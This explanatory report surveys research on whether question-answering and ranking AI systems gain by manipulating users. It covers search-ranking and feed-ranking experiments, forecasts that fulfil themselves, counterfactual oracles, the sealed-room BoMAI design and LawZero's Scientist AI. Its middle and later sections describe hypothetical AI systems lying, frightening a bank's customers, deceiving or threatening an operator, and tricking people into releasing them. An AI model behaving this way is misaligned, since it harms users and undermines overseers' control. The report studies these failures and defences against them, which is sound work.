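In a more recent trial, Anthropic asked people with PhD-level training in biology to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. It reported the results in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and they did significantly better than the six who had only the internet.

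No participant in that trial produced a complete protocol, and only two had fewer than four critical failures. A good protocol is also much easier to write than to carry out. But the difference between the two models fits Rodriguez and colleagues' suggestion that newer models give better advice. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures when it worked without a human participant, so the experts may have added little.

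A null result shows only that any effect was too small for the trial to detect. The pooled estimate of Hong and colleagues makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made success at a typical laboratory task more than about 2.6 times as likely. This limit is useful because experts and experienced forecasters had expected more. They had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did.

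The limit does not apply to later models. Most participants had finished before Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the trial, became available four days before the end. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains on biology tests were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm. Anthropic was assessing its own model, however, and MCNAIR called for larger tests with human participants in its review of the successor, Mythos 5.1.

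The value of restriction depends heavily on the answer. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. On present evidence, language models clearly help untrained people more than web search does with the written and computational parts of biology. They probably gave these people a modest advantage in the laboratory in 2025, and there is good reason to expect a larger one from the models of late 2026.

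### The order of search results

A search engine can influence its users even if every page in its index is harmless. The best-known evidence is *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

Participants read short descriptions of two candidates, then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. It gave everyone the same 30 real web pages about the election and varied only their order. One group saw pages favouring the first candidate at the top and pages favouring the opponent at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw a mixture.

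In Epstein and Robertson's large online experiment in the United States, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1% after the search. If half of the participants had supported that candidate beforehand, support would have risen to about 69%. Most participants did not notice the bias, and the researchers could hide it further by placing one page that favoured the opponent near the top of the results.

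The American participants were choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing. Real voters hear about candidates from many other sources. The experiment in India used real voters during the 2014 national election, and the increase was only about 11%. That could still decide a close race, but the experiment measured what people said immediately after one search, not how they voted.

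Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with two other researchers in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), which covered 3,600 people in 39 countries. They found an increase of 39.0%, close to the original result. A warning that the search results were biased reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages that favoured each candidate removed the effect completely.

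In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, a separate team (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) showed people with mild opinions a balanced set of search results on one of five debated topics and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Participants' attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view that most of the pages they had read supported.

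The two findings can be reconciled. People usually open the results near the top, so order matters when it determines which pages they read. Someone who reads a balanced selection anyway has less reason to be swayed by its order. In an index of a billion documents, nobody can read a balanced selection of everything, and the ranking almost completely determines which pages a user sees.

### Reordering social media feeds

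Social media companies rank posts in a similar way. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics test the effect of this ranking by changing what consenting users saw on their own accounts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one.

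People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes, knowledge of politics and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

In a related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed about 23,000 users less content from sources that shared their politics. Exposure to these sources fell by about a third over three months. The researchers had chosen eight attitudes to measure in advance, and none of them changed. The samples were large enough to rule out all but small effects from three months of reordering, but years of it might have a different effect.

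The comparison is also disputed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, so the experiment may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. Experiments of this kind also cannot show how publishers and politicians would behave if everyone's feed were different, because only the participants' feeds change.

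Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in attitude. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 participants, so they did not need the company's permission. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, participants who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

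Two points is a small change, though the researchers compare it to about three years of the usual trend in the United States. The result is relevant to systems restricted to ranking because the language model changed how participants felt just by sorting posts that other people had written.

In a 2023 experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed.

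This may help to explain the null results at Meta. If a ranking algorithm has already influenced which accounts people follow, turning it off for three months does not undo that influence. The experiments on the two companies' platforms also involved different years and algorithms, so the results need not conflict. Overall, short-term changes to a feed seem to have little or no effect on most political attitudes, and the effect depends heavily on what the ranking promotes.

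### When a ranker gains by changing its users

A ranking system can change users' opinions even if nobody intends it to. Engineers often train a ranker by rewarding it when users click, watch or come back. The ranker can get that reward by finding items that users already like. If it is also rewarded for what users do later, it can get more reward by changing what they like.

Suppose a news app shows each user 100 stories a week. A new user opens 30% of stories from a varied selection, but only 20% of angry political ones. After a week of angry stories, the same user becomes absorbed in the argument and opens 60% of them. A ranker trained to maximise this week's clicks shows the varied selection, because it brings 30 clicks rather than 20. Over ten weeks, the varied selection brings 300 clicks, while angry stories bring 20 in the first week and 60 in each of the other nine, or 560 in total.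 A ranker trained to maximise clicks over ten weeks therefore learns to show angry stories from the start.

In training, the ranker tries different selections on many users and repeats those that eventually bring more clicks. It can do this without understanding its effect on them. The result looks like an improvement to the company, since people use the app more and appear to be getting what they want.

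Rewarding only the next click removes most of this incentive, but the incentive can return through the way companies choose between rankers. Engineers commonly test two versions on different users for several weeks and keep the one that people use more. If one version happens to make its users more absorbed in angry stories, it wins the test, even though neither version was rewarded for anything after the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the problem in simulations, where learning programs rewarded only for immediate results began to change their surroundings to their own advantage once an outer process selected among them for performance over time.

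Developers could try to measure the change and penalise it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict, before a new ranker was deployed, how users' preferences would develop under it. They penalised rankers that would push preferences too far from a path the designers considered safe. In simulations, this avoided the manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged. But the designers have to decide which changes are acceptable, which is difficult because people's interests also change when they learn something.

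These results come from simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strongly it operates in real products. The closest real evidence is about which posts engagement-based ranking selects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the ones they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed people more angry posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. A ranker optimised only for the next click can produce this result, so the study does not show that the algorithm changed anyone's preferences to get more clicks later.

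### What a vetted index removes

Vetting the index works well against the harm that BehnamGhader and colleagues measured. If an operator had found and deleted the 520 harmful passages, none of the six retrievers could have returned them, no matter how capable the retriever was or how carefully a user phrased the request. A restricted system with a vetted index also gives no step-by-step help to a user who gets stuck, and such help may be the main thing a language model adds to what the web already offers.

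Vetting is less effective when the useful document is an ordinary scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a published paper of a kind that other biologists use for legitimate work. Deleting all such papers makes the system much less useful to those biologists, but keeping them leaves some help for malicious users. A capable retriever also makes it easier to find documents that are dangerous only in combination.

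A system can still influence users through ranking even if the vetting is perfect. The 30 pages that Epstein and Robertson used were ordinary web pages about an election, and a reviewer would have had no reason to remove any of them. To reduce this harm, an operator has to change how the system ranks pages. The operator can alternate between opposing views, as in the 2017 experiment, or stop training the ranker on its users' responses, so that training doesn't reward it for changing them. Vetting can even make the problem worse, because the people who decide what enters the index also decide which views users can find.

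## Would a system that only answers questions have reason to manipulate its users?

Whether a system that only answers questions has reason to manipulate its users depends on how it arrives at its answers and on what it gains from their effects. Even a system that only ranks content can gain by changing what its users like, if developers train it on weeks of clicks. A system that answers in its own words has far more ways to influence people. Writers on AI risk argued about whether such a system would manipulate people for years before anyone had built a general one, and later mathematical work made part of the dispute precise.

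### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that a powerful AI would not necessarily have a reason to manipulate anyone. He criticized the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group (now called MIRI), for assuming that any general AI would be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. He said the group had neglected the possibility of a tool, which works out the options and leaves every action to a person.

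Karnofsky (2012), in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps as an example of a system with no reason to trick users into following its advice. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps plans routes far better than people do, but it gains nothing if the driver takes the route it suggests.

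Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought it a "category error" to describe the resulting program as wanting anything. It might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but it would not deceive the user on purpose.

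Unlike an oracle in a sealed box, Karnofsky's tool needs no confinement because nothing in its program pushes it to get out. Writers who proposed boxes generally assumed that the AI inside had goals and would get out if it could.

One objection was that a planner has to gather data, which is already a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky replied that a tool would work from the data it had and, if more would help, display a recommendation to collect it. Another objection was that a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own program and would become an agent by doing so. Karnofsky thought that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and remain a tool.

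### Why a good answer takes a search

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued that answering questions seems to involve no goals only because people don't notice how much goes into it. Someone who is asked the time and replies "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal. But they wanted to answer, looked at a watch they had bought for the purpose, and used a brain that evolution had shaped over a very long time.

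Almost all possible answers to a hard question are useless. To find one of the few good ones, a system has to decide what information to get, which lines of reasoning to follow and perhaps how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky called this "optimization pressure" and considered it dangerous in any system that was much more powerful than people and did not share their values. For example, a badly designed oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

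Yudkowsky also considered a proposal to give the AI a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Suppose the designers attach an infinite penalty to every other effect. The AI runs on a computer with a spinning hard drive, whose gravity moves objects outside the room by a minute distance, and chaotic processes such as the weather can turn minute differences into large ones. Every option therefore carries the infinite penalty, so the rule provides no basis for choosing between them. The designers could try to exempt effects that don't matter, but they would then have to define which effects matter to people, which is the problem they hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle's goal would be hard to specify correctly, but he did not conclude that an oracle was impossible.

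Karnofsky found the passage about goals vague. He objected that Google Maps picks a good route from an enormous number of possible ones without trying to influence anybody. This is a fair objection, because searching hard for an answer is different from trying to change the world, and Yudkowsky still had to explain how one would lead to the other.

### The parts of a planner

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, went through a short program that Karnofsky had sketched. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action with the best outcome to the user. Yudkowsky counted four parts that Karnofsky had named but not explained: understanding the user's wishes, modelling the world, searching through possible plans and explaining the answer.

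The search cannot cover every possible action, although the sketch assumes that it does. Even in route planning, some common methods guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 60 minutes, the planner may suggest one that takes 90. For harder problems there may be no guarantee, and the resulting plan depends partly on which plans the search finds easily.

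Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much a superhuman search might involve. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods, not by thinking faster in the usual way. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, which is much more than looking up a route.

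The explanation matters most for manipulation. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the designers would probably want the system to prefer plans that people can understand. It would then have to predict how users will react to what it tells them and choose its words accordingly.

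Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost and make the report true.

Changing what the system aims for does not obviously help. In the example, it scores well if it aims for users to hold accurate beliefs about what will happen. If it aims only for a good result, it may tell users something false that leads them to do the right thing. If it aims for happy users, it has a reason to talk them into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain, but in each one the system chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool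 was not supposed to do.

### Where the two disagree

Their disagreement is clearest in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky suggested starting from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-maximising agent. A program would compute or approximate AIXI's best plan. One fixed routine would print the plan in readable form, and another would answer questions about its effects. Neither routine would choose its words for their effect on the reader. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means.

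Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a bad basis for this. It predicts only its own inputs, and its internal models could represent the world in any form, so a fixed translation routine could not interpret them. A useful explanation also has to leave things out. Suppose a plan to free up computer storage works by overwriting everyone's music. A system with no information that people value music may not mention the loss, while one that lists every consequence will produce a list too long for anyone to finish. Yudkowsky accepted that someone might build a superhuman planner that people could understand even though it didn't reason about its readers, but he expected this to be hard at the least.

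They therefore disagreed mainly about whether the display can remain a fixed routine as the plans become harder to understand. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers had repeatedly built good interfaces for software whose calculations no user could follow. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers could, but neither man checked.

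A commenter on Karnofsky's critique noticed an ambiguity in the first step that can cause trouble even if the display is a fixed routine. When the program predicts the outcome of an action, it might predict what happens if people *carry out* the action or if the program *displays* it. Suppose a driver always ignores advice to leave the motorway. A program that compares routes will still recommend the faster side road. A program that compares possible messages also only displays text, but it has a reason to lie if it predicts that a false accident warning will get the driver home sooner.

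By 2016 Karnofsky had become more doubtful about tools. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. The plan to inspect a tool's reasoning had also relied on seeing how a system reached its conclusions, which deep learning made very hard. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools but thought they would more likely prove infeasible. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) also quotes the writer Gwern's objection that tools will be less intelligent and efficient than agents.

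In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that in 2012 it had seemed likely that experts were unconcerned about AI risk because they had a good argument, and the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate. After meeting people in the field, Karnofsky concluded that they had mostly not considered the question. This was Karnofsky's main reason for taking AI risk more seriously, and it had little to do with how tools work. It removes a reason to trust the distinction but does not refute it.

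### When a forecast changes what happens

Much of the dispute depended on whether it makes sense to describe a program as having goals. The mathematics of forecasting can be applied without settling that question, because it assumes only that the system gives whichever answer has the highest expected score.

Developers can reward honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome, minus (p² + (1 − p)²). If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 50% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%.

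This works because the forecast has no effect on the rain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect the outcome. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the actual probability of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

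Three forecasts come true exactly: 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points, or self-fulfilling predictions. The table applies the quadratic rule to them and to the two extreme forecasts.

| Published chance of a bank run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
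| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI scores best by forecasting that a run is certain. This forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding a run, but it makes a run very likely at a bank that would have been fairly safe if the AI had forecast a 10% chance. The AI makes this forecast only because it scores better when the outcome is more predictable, which in this example it can achieve by frightening the bank's customers.

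Honesty alone would not protect the bank either. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both perfectly accurate and have the same expected score, so an AI that reported only self-fulfilling predictions would have no reason to prefer the one that makes the bank more likely to survive.

The problem goes beyond this example and this scoring rule. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability earns the top score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations where only one prediction is self-fulfilling, but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, an accurate forecast that is less than certain almost never gets the best score.

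If the true chance of a run is 90%, a forecast of 91% lowers the AI's expected score by only 0.0002, while each percentage point by which the forecast raises the true chance adds about 0.016. An AI that can influence the outcome even slightly therefore gains by exaggerating a little.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in a system's forecasts, and this limit shrinks as the forecasts have less effect on the outcome. In their simulations of a simple hypothetical setting, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

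A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring answer arbitrarily close to a self-fulfilling one. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, which include most questions people would want to ask an oracle.

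### Predicting a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with simpler arithmetic. An oracle publishes a prediction of a company's profit, and investors and customers respond to it. The actual profit is 0.7 times what the company would have made without a prediction, plus 0.6 times the prediction.

Suppose the company would have made 6 without a prediction. If the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong, even though it was accurate before anyone read it. A prediction x comes true only if the profit equals x, which means x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5. An oracle penalized for every error in its published predictions therefore does best by predicting 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have made otherwise.

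The oracle doesn't have to plan this. Suppose its developers reset the prediction each year to the company's profit from the year before, while the underlying business stays the same. The prediction goes from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, then to about 9.53, and approaches 10.5. The developers see the errors shrink every year and may conclude that the oracle is learning about the company, even though the shrinking errors come from the company adjusting to the predictions.

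A forecast of 10.5 is accurate, and that might satisfy some investors, but they can no longer use it to judge how good the business is. If a more capable oracle were asked a question with many self-fulfilling answers, it would be choosing which of several futures people get.

### An oracle that earns its reward only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive without the limit on answer length that their low-bandwidth oracle has. After the oracle produces an answer, a random process decides whether anyone will see it. Most of the time, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it until the outcome is known, then rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

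The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle's expected reward is 1% of the score it expects when nobody reads the answer. Multiplying every score by 1% doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the oracle should give its best estimate of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. In that world the answer can't affect F, so the oracle can't gain by steering events.

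In the example, the oracle predicts 6. People who read the prediction will then see the company make 7.8. An answer that tricked someone into releasing the oracle would earn it nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the training method on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would have ranged from 0 to 25 if no prediction were published. The network received feedback only when its prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. Under their formula, publishing a perfect counterfactual prediction raises a company's profit by 30%, so the prediction for the most profitable company ends up 7.5 too low.

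The experiment confirms that training can produce the counterfactual answer. It does not test safety, since a network of this size could not have manipulated anyone. It also suggests that training requires many questions. If 1% of answers are erased, the developers have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

For some purposes, people need the counterfactual answer. For example, the oracle might predict that a bank will fail if nobody reads the prediction. Regulators can then read it and step in to prevent the failure.

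Other questions don't suit the design. The automatic system has to score the answer with no person involved, so the question must be about something it can measure. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. Requests for advice or for the design of a machine have the same problem, because the answer's value may become clear only when somebody uses it. The oracle also can't forecast what will happen after people read its forecast.

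The designers also need discipline, because an erasure leaves them without an answer and they may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's prediction, which brings back the influence that the designers wanted to exclude. The design also depends on the security of the automatic scoring system, because an oracle that could tamper with it would have a new way to gain reward.

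### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposed a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) for tasks that only a person can judge, such as constructing a good argument. "Myopic" means that it aims only for reward in the current episode, which is one session with a human operator.

The operator and the computer share a sealed room. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining time. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so it has nothing to gain from acquiring power outside the room.

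This reasoning assumes that BoMAI understands its own situation. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer stores the rewards in its memory, so BoMAI might come to believe that its real reward is whatever number the memory holds later. It could then gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that eventually changes the number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one.

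Their solution is to make BoMAI favour explanations that need little computer memory to work out what happens during an episode. An explanation in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs memory only for the room, while one in which outside events affect the current reward needs more. Each extra unit of memory multiplies an explanation's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, an explanation that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

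Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate explanation of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true explanation. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually settling permanently on harmless explanations approaches 1 as β approaches zero. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

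The word "eventually" is a serious limitation, because the proof doesn't cover what BoMAI might do before then. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but their argument for it is informal. Their evidence for the assumption about memory is also weak. They cite a public leaderboard for game-like tasks where, among the better programs, those for larger environments used more memory.

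Nobody could run BoMAI. It would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues themselves call it "wildly intractable". Other developers could still borrow the arrangement of the room and the rule that all rewards end before any answer leaves the room.

Even if BoMAI worked perfectly, it would still have a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room. It earns its reward by being convincing, so its answers need to be correct only where the operator can spot errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They think people can safely correct such mistakes by trial and error, because BoMAI has no further plans for the outside world. That may be too optimistic, since an operator who leaves with a convincing but faulty drug design could do great harm with it, even though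 BoMAI would gain nothing.

BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

A machine scores the counterfactual oracle's answers, so the oracle has no operator to deceive, but it can only handle questions that a machine can score. BoMAI can take on almost any task because a person judges the results, but this gives it an incentive to manipulate that person.

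### An agent that acts only through text

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin, Hutter and colleagues (2026) consider whether a highly capable AI has to be an agent. They accept that a system could in theory be intelligent without being an agent, and mention designs such as Scientist AI, which would explain observations without acting on the world. But they argue that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent. Its actions are the texts it produces, though it acts through a narrower channel and has less control than other agents.

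In a "persistent" world, which carries on from one question to the next, today's answer can affect tomorrow's question. Genewein and colleagues argue that even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise future prediction errors would have an incentive to control events, because events it controls are easier to predict. It would also have an incentive to get users to ask questions with more predictable answers.

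Suppose an oracle correctly answers 90% of routine questions and 60% of unusual ones, and users ask equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If its replies discourage users from asking unusual questions until these make up only a tenth of the total, its accuracy rises to 87%, even though it answers neither kind of question any better. Its users have learned to stop asking about the things they most needed help with.

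Genewein and colleagues make this point briefly, citing Armstrong's earlier work, and report no experiment supporting it. It also applies only to a system that gains from its performance on later questions. Like a search ranker, a language model trained only on fixed text gains nothing by influencing its users, but one trained on users' responses can gain from doing so.

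## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its answers?

If a system manipulates people only because it gains from what they do next, developers could remove the gain by training it only to explain a fixed record of the past. This is the main idea of Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., July 2026) added a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe.

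The design is a response to what they call "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no developer specified. They trace it to how companies train language models. A model first learns to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the answers that human raters prefer, so the model learns to please them.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the means of acting on the world. A Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible but little goal-directedness and few affordances. Limiting its output to a probability is a function restriction. The training method is closer to what Bostrom called motivation selection, because it is meant to keep the system from having any goals.

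### Sorting claims from facts

A lot of what people write is false, so LawZero would not train its predictor on raw text. Software would first label every record as either a fact or a claim. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called this step "truthification", and LawZero now calls it contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records only that a certain source made the statement at a certain time. For example, the data would record as true that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but would not present the claim itself as a fact.

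Facts and communication acts have different syntax, so a user can ask whether something is true by using factual syntax, or what somebody would say by using the syntax of communication acts.

Verified facts are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in fields like politics and psychology. To give the predictor practice in these latter fields, training makes it treat the truth of each claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. If someone wrote that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, as well as the probability of other explanations, such as the writer belonging to a group that believes this. Statisticians call these unobserved explanations latent variables.

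LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of a dangerous query: how likely is it that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin? If the raw data included a forum post recommending this method, the sorting software would record that a forum user claimed it works. Whether it does work would remain a latent variable.

### Estimating a probability

The predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns a number between 0 and 1, written Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D), which is the probability that follows from a starting belief, called the prior, and all the data in a fixed dataset D. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions.

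For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that might help, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. For the toxin query, the Explainer might propose that the forum user had tested the method. Suppose the predictor puts this at 50%, and gives the method a 90% chance of working if the user tested it and a 20% chance otherwise. The answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%, the figure in LawZero's example.

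Bengio and colleagues call a predictor's answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the prior, the data and the model, and not on what publishing it would achieve.

### Withholding a risky answer

The predictor's answer goes first to a scaffold, ordinary software that either releases or withholds it. The designers choose a harmful event in advance, such as someone being poisoned. The scaffold queries the same predictor for the probability of that event if the answer is released and the probability if it is withheld.

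In LawZero's example, releasing the 55% figure brings a 30% chance of harm. Suppose the chance is 1% if the scaffold withholds it. Bengio and colleagues compare the two risks using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

If the designers set the limit at 0.1, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the answer. A question about whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 carries about the same risk either way, so the user gets an answer.

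This guardrail counts only the risk that the answer adds. If the user could easily find the recipe elsewhere and harm was already 29% likely, the difference would be about 0.05, and the scaffold would release the answer. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where it is risky need a separate analysis.

LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to work less well on this design. The system would treat a prompt telling it to ignore its previous instructions only as a record that someone wrote those words. But in an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that a determined adversary can always find some way past an imperfect guardrail. The accuracy results allow for this too, because they show that confident errors become rare among the questions people normally ask, while an attacker searches for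 the questions that still produce them.

### Training that ignores consequences

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of a published answer. This training can penalise it for forecasting those effects badly, but not for causing them.

Training a predictor to have no stake in its answers rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. Developers also can't release several versions and keep the one that predicts best, because that version might have done so by making the world easier to predict. They may add what they observe after release to the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records. Companies that routinely test versions on users to choose between them would have to stop.

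The formal definition compares futures that are equally likely given the past. Let σ be any swap of such futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers swapped to match, and let J be the error that training is meant to reduce. The definition requires that J(Q) equal J(σQ) and that each training step treat Q and σQ alike.

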